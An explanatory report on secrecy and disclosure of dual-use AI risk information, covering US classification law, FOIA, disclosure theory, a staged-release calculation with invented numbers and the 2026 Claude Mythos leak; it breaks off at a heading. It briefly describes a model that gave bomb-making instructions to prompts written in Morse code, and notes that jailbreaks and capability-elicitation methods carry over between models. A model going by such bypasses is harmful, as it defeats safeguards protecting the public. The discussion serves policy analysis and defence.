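# Secrecy and disclosure in government handling of dual-use AI risk information

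## What the information is, who holds it and how governments keep it secret

Dual-use AI risk information is knowledge about an AI model that would help people protect themselves but also help someone do serious harm. It covers the model's dangerous capabilities, how well its safeguards hold, and what it has found, such as a flaw in widely used software. Developers usually learn these things first, through testing, often before the public can use the model.

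The developers are the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a field such as hacking or biology. Two government bodies also run these tests: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Independent evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, hold a smaller share of the results. Everyone else, including lawmakers and the engineers who keep hospitals and power grids running, depends on what these holders pass on.

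Governments have faced the same choice between disclosing and withholding information about nuclear weapon design, cryptography, bird flu research and software exploits. The right choice depends partly on the type of information and partly on what the law lets a government do with it.

### What an attacker would gain

The fact that a capability exists helps an attacker least. Someone who reads that a new model can break into web browsers gains neither the model nor a way into a browser. But a rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service can learn from it that developing the same capability would be worthwhile. Defenders such as banks can also respond by updating their software sooner, without knowing anything more.

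A test score also shows how strong a capability or safeguard is, and how one system compares with another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades systems on how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a system's safeguards. MLCommons published an overall grade for each system, but it gave results by type of hazard and type of attack only for all the systems pooled together. It withheld the breakdown for each system because that would have shown a misuser which one was weakest for a given purpose. Because it could not recall a result once published, MLCommons judged each item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. It expects to publish system-by-system results on child safety in later releases, after experts in that field advised that these would help organisations that respond to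 child sexual exploitation.

A specific weakness in a safeguard is more useful to an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix such a weakness by itself, often quickly, and the information is then much less dangerous.

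A testing method is harder to neutralise. Testers use prompts, added software tools or further training to draw out skills that a model does not display in ordinary use, and a technique that works on one model may work on the next. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as common ground between competitors, but warns that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

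Another kind of information is a specific flaw in somebody else's software, and security researchers have settled terms for discussing it. Suppose a clinic lets patients download their letters from web addresses that end in a number. The software never checks who is asking, so a patient who changes 1041 to 1042 can read a stranger's letter. The missing check is a vulnerability. A short program that runs through all the numbers and saves every letter is an exploit, and the corrected software that includes the check is the patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the patient who noticed the flaw tells the software's maker privately, agrees a delay (90 days is common), and publishes once clinics have had a chance to install the patch. The delay has to be limited because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime, which is called rediscovery, and keep quiet about it.

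The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are at the far end. Anyone who copies them has the model's whole capability, can train the safeguards away, and no longer needs the developer. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed a memo in June 2026 telling national security agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

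This ranking is rough, since a flaw in an obscure program may matter less than a jailbreak that works on the world's most popular chatbot, but it shows where coordinated disclosure fits. If a model finds a hole in a browser, the browser's maker can patch it, but no single company can patch the problem when a test reveals that a model is good at finding holes in general. Delaying disclosure then only gives some people time to prepare, and somebody has to choose who those people are.

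### How officials come to know

The most common route is probably a confidential briefing, in which a developer voluntarily tells officials what it has found. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, whose wording is typical, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, possibly including evaluation results, if a model reaches a critical capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such documents, gave the framework 50% for sharing results with those who need them. The company decides what any briefing contains, and it made no commitment to publish its evaluation reports. A briefing can include any of the kinds of information above except, in practice, the weights.

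Pre-release access lets government testers, or partners chosen by the government or the developer, use a model before the public can. Officials then depend less on the developer's account, though they still rely on it in part. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge, or because hidden instructions from the developer told it to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators who can see those instructions can tell which is the case. It sorts the information a developer might share into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, and weighs the gain in accuracy from internal evaluation results against the added risk of a breach. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 now provides a presidential basis for pre-release access, as part of the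 push on AI cybersecurity and frontier models that Edwards (2026) reported in June in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*.

Some laws require developers to report certain risks and incidents. Governments can also test any model already on sale, without needing permission, and discover jailbreaks or capabilities that the developer missed. Intelligence agencies may be the only source of information about a foreign laboratory's unreleased model.

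Independent evaluators often work under the developer's terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a company, assumes that they would show the developer their full findings before publishing anything. Under its most cautious option, the evaluators would disclose only that a review took place, its purpose, its dates and the developer's name. This keeps vulnerabilities and trade secrets confidential, but leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the developer fixed what the evaluators found.

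### Classification in the United States

The strongest tool officials have for keeping risk information from others is classification, the formal marking of information as secret because its release would damage national security. The United States classifies most such secrets under a presidential order, not a statute. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed, still governs the system. In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules, and a formal ISOO notice (2026) that month also relies on it.

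An official who wants to classify a piece of information for the first time must satisfy four conditions together.

1. The official must hold "original classification authority". The president and vice president have it, as do agency heads and others whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations in ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025): 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. Many more people apply the markings, because anyone who copies or summarises classified material carries its marking forward without needing this authority.
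2. The US government must own the information, control it, or have produced it, whether directly or through someone working on its behalf.
3. The information must fall under one of eight subjects. Several could fit an AI finding: cryptology, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.
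4. The official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order contains no test for distinguishing the last two. It defines damage as harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, so information about a model would not qualify just because the model helps criminals defraud pensioners. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and if they are in doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one.

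The official who classifies information also sets a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If no earlier date is possible, the default is 10 years. The ordinary maximum is 25 years, with exceptions for human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Because 10 years is a very long time in AI, the option to choose an event is more useful. An official could, for example, keep a software flaw secret until its patch is released.

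To read classified information, a person must have a clearance (formally, a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. These requirements are awkward for AI risk because an engineer at a water company who ought to hear about a new kind of attack may well have no clearance. In an emergency, an agency head may tell such a person, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, and must keep both the detail and the number of recipients to a minimum.

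Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An agency therefore could not properly classify an AI test result to hide its staff's mistakes in running the test or to spare the developer embarrassment. These bans do not address every concern about overuse, because an agency may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. A table of published test scores might do that.

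The bans are hard to enforce. People with authorised access to a secret may challenge its classification, and members of the public may ask for a declassification review. Either kind of case can reach an interagency appeals panel. ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them brought because an agency had missed its deadline for a response or a decision. The office's annual report lists overclassification among the system's "longstanding systemic issues". In the 2024 fiscal year, ISOO inspectors examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Eight fell short of the order's requirements in some respect.

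### Why a laboratory's own discovery stays outside

The second condition decides most AI cases. Suppose a company finds, on its own computers and at its own expense, that its new model can write exploits for a common operating system. Officials cannot classify the finding, even if it is as dangerous as any government secret, because the government did not produce it and does not own or control it. The company's staff would therefore break no classification rule by publishing it.

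Some information can be classified once the government becomes involved. Government contractors, licensees and grantees who produce information they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. When CAISI tests a model, the government produces the results, so an official can classify them. When a company briefs officials, the notes and assessments they write afterwards are government information, but under the order's wording the company's original files are not. The order does not define "control", which leaves room for dispute over whether the government controls a model or document that a developer lends it. A company may therefore know from its own tests a fact that also appears in a government report classified Secret.

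Congress has gone further in two fields. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapon information, known as Restricted Data, and patent law allows secrecy orders on inventions. A similar law for AI research would raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that it would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Classifying a document does not by itself let the government block its publication. The Pentagon Papers, a Defense Department study of the Vietnam War, were already marked as classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, but the government still had to ask the courts to stop publication, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1971.

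Mark and Scher think, however, that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because weights are instructions to a machine that no human reads as an argument. This is a prediction, since the law on software as speech is unsettled. If they are right, the release of weights, the item most useful to an attacker, would also be the easiest for a legislature to restrict.

### Weaker tools

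Holders use contracts to protect information that classification does not cover. A nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it, and a company that signs one with a government tester usually remains free to discuss its own model. Researchers can also restrict their own findings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a form for every finding it withholds, stating who could misuse the finding, how bad the harm would be, whether redaction would be enough, how far the restriction goes and when the committee will review it. A public log would record that the restriction exists. American classification requires a reason and a declassification date but has no public log, and an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified.

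Agencies label sensitive material below the classified levels "controlled unclassified information". The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), another executive order, created this category to replace the markings each agency had invented. It covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, including privacy and business data. Adoption has been slow. ISOO found that half of the agencies had a finished policy by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The Commerce Department was among them, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish at the end of 2029.

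The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) works from the other direction. It gives the public a right to federal records, and an agency that wants to refuse a request must point to an exemption. Four matter most for AI:

- Exemption 1 covers records that an agency has properly classified under an executive order.
- Exemption 3 covers records that another statute tells agencies to withhold, provided that the statute leaves them no discretion, sets particular criteria or names particular types of matter.
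- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government, which makes it the natural shelter for a developer's briefing.
- Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, such as advice and drafts that precede a decision.

None of the four requires the company that supplied the record to keep it secret. FOIA does not cover the company's own files, so when a private laboratory first makes a discovery, officials cannot make it secret and the public has no right to see it under the Act.

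Congress can ask for information that a citizen cannot, but a newer order makes that information harder to get. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reported that they must also withhold communications that the White House or an agency deems to be under executive privilege, the doctrine that lets presidents keep some internal communications confidential. Companies that refuse risk losing their contracts and their eligibility for new ones. They must also coordinate their "appropriate responses" with the administration, according to NPR's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026). The order's wording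 covers AI developers with federal contracts, and a confidential briefing to officials is a communication with the executive branch. If a congressional committee asked such a company what it had told the government about a dangerous model, the company would have to notify the White House, which could tell it to withhold the answer.

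## The arguments for private briefings and for public disclosure

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model can usually publish the finding, tell officials in confidence or keep quiet. People argued about such choices long before AI. One slogan, from the Second World War, was "loose lips sink ships". Another, from computer security, is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is not safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each slogan is right.

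### When disclosure helps defenders

Swire, a legal scholar, separates two effects. Disclosure helps attackers if it tells them about a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It helps defenders if it shows them how to fix the weakness, or alerts more of them to it. Either effect can be large or small, so there are four cases:

| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell defenders, and try to keep attackers from hearing |
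| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain: secrecy hardly matters | Military: keep the secret |

In an earlier paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire contrasted a military base, which hides its booby traps, with a software developer, who must reveal a good deal about the code before other people will trust it. The two cases differ partly in how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works well against a first attack, but an attacker who can probe a defence repeatedly and with little effort soon learns what the defender hid. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all face such attacks.

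Unlike some other defenders, an army can tell its own side from the enemy and order its units to act. Swire concludes that disclosure does more good where many outsiders use a system, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to put a defence in place. Hospitals and water companies fit that description well.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that keeping a weak safeguard secret gains little time once an AI system is on sale, because anyone with an account can keep probing it. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased system, however, so its developer can keep a capability secret until release, or until a rival builds something similar.

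Swire did not think the open-source view was always right, even for software. He thought it depended on attackers already knowing everything relevant, which is often not the case. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog replied that disclosure does little harm if attackers already know enough, even if they don't know everything.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. To judge how much it helps attackers, they consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. A foreign intelligence agency with its own AI laboratory may learn nothing new from a published hacking method, and a teenager may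 not be able to follow it, but a criminal gang with two good programmers could gain a great deal.

Disclosure helps defenders only if a solution exists and can spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many programs install the patch automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of his own field, computer security.

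Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, they exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

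The paper's examples were mostly fake text and fake voices, so its conclusion does not directly apply to a model that breaks into servers. Such a model threatens software, where, according to the paper, disclosure often helps defenders. Disclosure would be much less likely to help defenders if a test found that the same model can help design a virus for which no vaccine exists. A developer could therefore have good reason to publish one test result and withhold another from the same model.

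### The case for private briefings

The simplest argument for private briefings is that they give defenders a head start. If a developer publishes a flaw on the day it finds it, attackers and defenders learn of it at the same time, but defenders may have to install a fix on a million machines. Advocates of openness accept this argument for specific flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends coordinated disclosure for them.

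Officials may also need time to decide whether a release should go ahead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, officials who first read about the danger on release day learn of it too late. Anthropic's private briefings to officials about its Claude Mythos model in 2026 gave them earlier notice than an announcement would have.

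Another argument is that a warning can point people toward ways to cause harm. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One form is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, where the details themselves are dangerous. The idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission was an idea hazard, because a capable reader could work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent possibility, even one that is already in the open literature.

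Attention hazards matter most for AI warnings. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and little idea which will work, and a public warning shortens the search. Bostrom observes that the better defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A criminal could use a published list of the tasks at which a model most alarmed its testers to decide where to start, even though the list would contain no instructions.

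Bostrom also notes that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A briefing is therefore least likely to attract attention when outsiders don't know it took place, which becomes harder to ensure as more officials and companies are briefed. Bostrom's paper lists possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so it gives reasons for care with a particular warning but does not show that officials should keep such warnings secret as a rule.

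Private briefings may also make companies more candid. A developer that expects its reports to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has an incentive to test less or to make the reports noncommittal. In private, its engineers can admit that they do not know whether a safeguard will work. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. After the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings, members voiced less dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall.

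Officials also need room for doubt. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (the Moynihan Commission), which Congress set up to review the American system, argued in its *Overview* (1997) that secrecy lets policymakers explore options and discard bad ones before they commit themselves. But the evidence on candour concerns deliberations, so it is a good reason to keep private an argument about what a test result means, but a weaker reason to withhold the result.

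The last argument for private briefings is that officials know things they cannot say in public. Suppose a developer finds that its model is unusually good at breaking into a controller that water companies use, and an intelligence agency knows from an informant that a foreign government is studying the same controller. Together, these facts call for urgent action, but the agency cannot publish what it knows without endangering the informant. The Moynihan Commission warned that losing even one source may deter others from helping. The developer and the agency can combine what they know only in a closed meeting, and advocates of disclosure have no good substitute for that. Still, the need to protect the informant does not justify keeping the developer's finding from water companies.

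### The case for public disclosure

Most of the people who must defend against a new capability will never attend a briefing. They include the people who update the computers at every school, dental practice and small manufacturer, and officials have no list of them, let alone security clearances for them. Other AI developers may need to know too. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak for one language model often works on others, so a tester who tells only the first model's developer leaves the rest exposed.

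A group of academics and policy experts, whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice in 2024, argues in its report that policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms and governments have limited resources. The group thinks developers can safely publish general details of a risk, especially one already demonstrated in other models, but can give sensitive commercial information to the government in confidence instead.

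Bommasani and colleagues also write that computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity will not work for AI. Shevlane and Dafoe told AI researchers not to take the analogy with computer security for granted. The analogy is persuasive where the danger comes from flaws that someone can patch, but much less so for biology or fraud.

Outsiders also catch mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's own testers, since thousands of people are willing to test models, and that they have no commercial ties to the developer. If a government keeps its test results secret, outsiders cannot repeat a test and tell the government's testers that they underrated a model because they prompted it badly. In 1970, according to the Moynihan Commission, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board similarly found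 that classification of technical work "may easily do far more harm than good" by stifling critical discussion and review.

Publishing results is of limited use if outsiders are not allowed to check them. Many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, and researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to protect independent evaluators acting in good faith.

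When only a small group knows of a danger, it may also do nothing about it. Bommasani and colleagues describe how oil companies handled climate research. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. A Stanford engineer later told a secret industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that briefing, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. Tobacco companies likewise confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty.

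These companies were protecting their profits, and officials have different incentives, but they also have reasons to wait. They may fear causing alarm, offending a supplier or admitting that they have no remedy, and if the public does not know about the warning, nobody will ask how they responded.

Publication does not guarantee action either. Researchers published warnings in the 1970s that computer systems were insecure, but in 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, still spread to between 5% and 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Many of the underlying weaknesses remained years later. Some scholars call pursuing disclosure without substantive change "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues reply that public information lets journalists, academics and campaigners put pressure on companies, and that a government should plan in advance how it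 will use what it learns. Such a plan matters because a published test score protects people only if someone is responsible for responding to it.

Secret warnings also create a risk of favouritism. A bank that hears early can protect itself while its rival remains exposed, and if the warning comes with early use of the model, it may gain a commercial lead as well. The Moynihan Commission thought officials were prone to mix secrecy that protects the nation with secrecy that increases their own power. Companies have their own motives, and Swire's 2006 paper *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* considers how both competition and security affect what an organisation reveals. If the rules for choosing recipients are also secret, a firm left off the list cannot tell whether officials judged it unsuitable or forgot it. Critics can raise this objection to any unpublished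 scheme, including the US government's framework for testing AI models.

The broadest argument concerns voters. The commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. Officials made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995, just under 400,000 of them Top Secret. Government vaults held more than 1.5 billion pages that were over 25 years old and still classified.

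The commission argued that overclassification makes real secrets harder to keep, because people stop respecting the markings. It said that officials of unquestioned loyalty leaked classified information almost routinely to win policy disputes, which rewarded the least scrupulous. The commission did not want to abolish secrecy, but it proposed a law that would make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Its members in Congress then introduced a Government Secrecy Act, whose background the Congressional Research Service described in *Managing Secrecy*. Today's four conditions for classifying information still do not require officials to weigh that benefit.

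AI may make the problem worse because the government and its suppliers can both prefer silence. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that states hesitate to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and that developers have commercial and contractual reasons not to discuss failures in those areas. The most consequential uses are therefore the least visible, and voters who do not know that a government relies on a model have no reason to ask how well it works.

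### Staged release, with invented numbers

Many people would combine the two approaches by telling a few defenders first and everyone else later. OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, its text-generating model, and released them in stages over several months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, argued that OpenAI's delay was too long, since software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that a delay suited to software is a good guide for AI, but the students showed that outsiders can undercut a staged release by building the model themselves before it ends.

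A calculation with invented numbers shows what the delay depends on. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a common kind of business server, which owners can protect with an update. Trusted firms own 40% of the servers and patch them at an even rate over 2 months. Everyone else owns the other 60% and takes 4 months. Attackers rediscover the capability in month 6.

The measure of harm is exposure, which is the share of servers still unpatched multiplied by the number of months attackers can use the capability. An exposure of 1 means every server is open for one month. When a group patches at an even rate, on average half of its servers are open during the patching, so the calculations halve the exposure for that period.

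If officials tell only the trusted firms, those firms finish patching long before month 6. The others learn of the danger and start patching when the attacks begin. Exposure is 0.6 × 4 ÷ 2 = 1.2.

If officials tell everyone at once and attackers can use the news immediately, both groups are exposed while they patch. The trusted firms add 0.4 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.4 to the others' 1.2, which makes 1.6. Attackers will usually need some time, though. If they need *d* months, up to two, exposure falls to

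0.1 × (2 − *d*)² + 0.075 × (4 − *d*)²

where the first term is for the trusted firms and the second for everyone else. A delay of one month gives about 0.78. The result equals 1.2, the figure for telling only trusted firms, when *d* is about 0.43 months, or 13 days. In this example, then, officials who expect attackers to need more than two weeks should prefer telling everyone to telling only the trusted firms.

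Under a staged plan, officials tell trusted firms first and the public two months later. By then the trusted firms have finished preparing, and only those who weren't briefed are exposed.

| Plan | Attackers use the news at once | Attackers need one month |
|---|---|---|
| Tell trusted firms only | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tell everyone at once | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| Tell trusted firms, then the public after 2 months | 1.2 | 0.68 |
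| Staged plan, but everyone hears on the first day | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| Staged plan, but attackers alone hear on the first day | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The staged plan does at least as well as the other two if the secret holds. If a newspaper publishes the secret on the first day, the trusted firms lose their head start and the plan becomes the same as telling everyone at once. An unnoticed theft on the first day is much worse, because 60% of the servers stay fully exposed until the public announcement in month 2, when their owners begin patching. Exposure reaches 2.8 if the attackers can act at once. Secret-holders have to take this possibility seriously, since the WannaCry attack of 2017 used an exploit stolen from the NSA.

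The example also understates the case for secrecy by assuming that attackers are certain to rediscover the capability. If they might never find it, telling only the trusted firms looks better. When attackers need one month to exploit publicly disclosed information, telling only those firms beats the staged plan if the chance of rediscovery is below about 56%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and a rival developer's next model could change it suddenly.

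The sum also counts a hospital's server the same as a toy shop's, and assumes that the warning is correct and that updates will solve the problem. Above all, it leaves out accountability. If officials tell only the trusted firms, the owners of the other 60% may never discover that officials knew of the danger six months before the attacks and chose not to warn them. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude civilian control and similar benefits from their framework, and say that it should therefore be only one input to a decision about publishing. With those benefits included, disclosure could be right even where it makes security slightly worse.

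### Overseers with security clearance

A government that keeps a warning from the public can still show it to overseers with clearance, such as a committee of legislators. The Moynihan Commission's proposed law stated that it gave no authority to withhold information from Congress. Bommasani and colleagues also accept that disclosure only to an agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be appropriate. Such overseers could ask why officials chose certain firms, or why a warning went unread for a month, without informing attackers.

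A legal right to see classified material does not always cover important secrets. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, Australia, France, Germany and India could lawfully receive a report within 72 hours of their government authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. Such a weapon can start operations without a human approving each attack. Five of the six bodies had some legal basis for seeing classified material, but at most one, the American pair of congressional intelligence committees, could receive the report, and only for operations under intelligence law, not military law.

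The laws that grant access often exclude current operations. Australia's committee cannot review particular operations. Britain's committee can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything ongoing, so the prime minister can veto scrutiny of their own government. Canada's rule, which Malik and colleagues discuss separately, is milder. A minister can block a review of an ongoing activity, but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends.

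The comparison rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the statutes, and it concerns weapons. Some of these bars might not apply to a test result, because it is not a military operation. But the bars could apply once an agency starts using the model in an operation, when overseers would most want to know how dangerous it is.

Officials can evade a law that requires notification if they can avoid the event that triggers it. Malik and colleagues originally proposed requiring a report once the government had determined internally who was responsible for the weapon's actions, but they concede that an executive could avoid reporting by never making that determination. Similarly, if officials must notify a committee when they conclude that an AI model poses a serious risk, they can keep the question under review indefinitely. Malik and colleagues would instead attach the duty to the authorisation,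 a step the government cannot skip if it wants to use the weapon. For AI, the equivalent might be a confidential briefing or the start of a government test.

They would also let overseers question the technical staff in closed session. A misleading letter is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under questioning. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea among bodies that oversee classified work. Even if the questioning works, the overseers must keep the secret too. If a committee learned in the first month that officials had warned only the trusted firms, it could object in private but could not tell the other owners to patch their servers.

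## The Claude Mythos leak of March 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attempted something close to a staged release of Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. It planned to let defenders use the model first. An accidental disclosure made the model's existence public on 26 March, before Anthropic had announced the model or the plan.

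The company was also in a dispute with the government it would have to brief. In February it had refused to remove safeguards that stopped the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies suspected of helping spies, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. A judge blocked the ban on the same evening that the leak became news (Oreskovic, *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model*, 2026).

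### The draft announcement

The leak began because the software that runs Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public by default. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, an article for *Fortune*, that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who searched for them. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had each found the material. Much of it was discarded images and logos, but it also included a file about an employee's parental leave and a plan for a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic removed public access to the files after *Fortune* alerted it.

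One file was a draft blog post announcing Mythos, laid out as a web page with headings and a publication date. Anthropic called the model "by far the most powerful" it had developed and claimed that it scored much higher in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and that the company expected a wave of models whose ability to exploit vulnerabilities would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". None of the passages Nolan quoted identified a particular flaw or explained how to attack one.

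The draft also contained a plan to help defenders. Anthropic would release the model first to selected organisations, to give them a head start in strengthening their code, and would share what it learned about the model's near-term risks. The model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was testing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" with a small group of early customers. The spokesperson said the company considered the model "a step change". Anthropic blamed "human error" for the exposure and described the files as early drafts of material it had considered publishing. In the statements Nolan quoted, the spokesperson did not repeat the claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model.

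### What Anthropic told officials

On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The report is the earliest dated account of the briefings.

Anthropic later said that it had briefed senior officials across the government "prior to any external release", according to a spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The briefings covered the model's full capabilities for attack and defence, its risks and how the company was managing them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in mid-April that the company had talked to the administration about Mythos and would do so about later models. "The government has to know about this stuff," he said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder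 confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

The spokesperson's phrase "external release" leaves unclear when the briefings began. If it includes the early customers who were already testing Mythos on 26 March, the briefings began before the leak, but if it means only the formal release on 7 April, they may have begun after the leak. The earlier date seems more likely because, three days after the leak, Axios described the warnings as already under way, but no official or company has published a date.

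Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported that, according to a company official, Anthropic had briefed CISA, which helps civilian bodies defend their computers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The White House was also briefed, and the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) reported that this briefing helped alarm Vice President JD Vance. In early April, about a week before the release, Vance held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined him. Vance warned that the new models could help attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water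 plants, and that local governments could not cope with such attacks.

The heads of the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were also on the call, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). But no published list of participants includes anyone representing small-town banks or water plants.

### Project Glasswing

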